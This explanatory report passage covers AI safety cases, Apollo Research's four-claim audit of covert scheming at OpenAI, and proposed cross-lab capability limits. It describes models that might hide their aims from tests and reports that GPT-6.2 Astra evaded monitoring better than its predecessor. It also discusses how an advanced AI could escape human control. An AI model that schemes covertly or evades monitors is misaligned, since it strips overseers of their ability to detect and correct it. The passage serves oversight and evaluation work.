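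A safety case can use evidence beyond test scores, including facts about how a model was trained and what it can access. It is still not a proof, because it relies on inferring behaviour in untested situations from behaviour in tested ones, and the testing claim disputes that inference. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, and its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that completing it would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up.

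### Evaluators inside the laboratories

So far, the companies have produced most of this evidence about themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI models.

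Apollo's part is the closest to the question of hidden preferences. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and examine four claims, which thezvi lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not give models an incentive to work covertly against their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

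A model that hid its aims well would satisfy the second and third claims, because both concern behaviour. They are much stronger evidence if the fourth claim is true, because such a model would then leave traces in its reasoning. But OpenAI's own results cast doubt on the fourth claim, since GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests. The first claim is useful because it does not depend on how the model behaves when someone is watching.

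Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi regards the four organisations as credible but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. The agreements are a pilot, and their findings will come after GPT-6.2 Astra's release.

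OpenAI has also proposed rules that would apply to every laboratory. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. By 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had suggested shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies could pass a limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it far exceeded human understanding. For the first limit, they would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

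The limits would need a common measure of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI favours using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, alongside other tests. Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.
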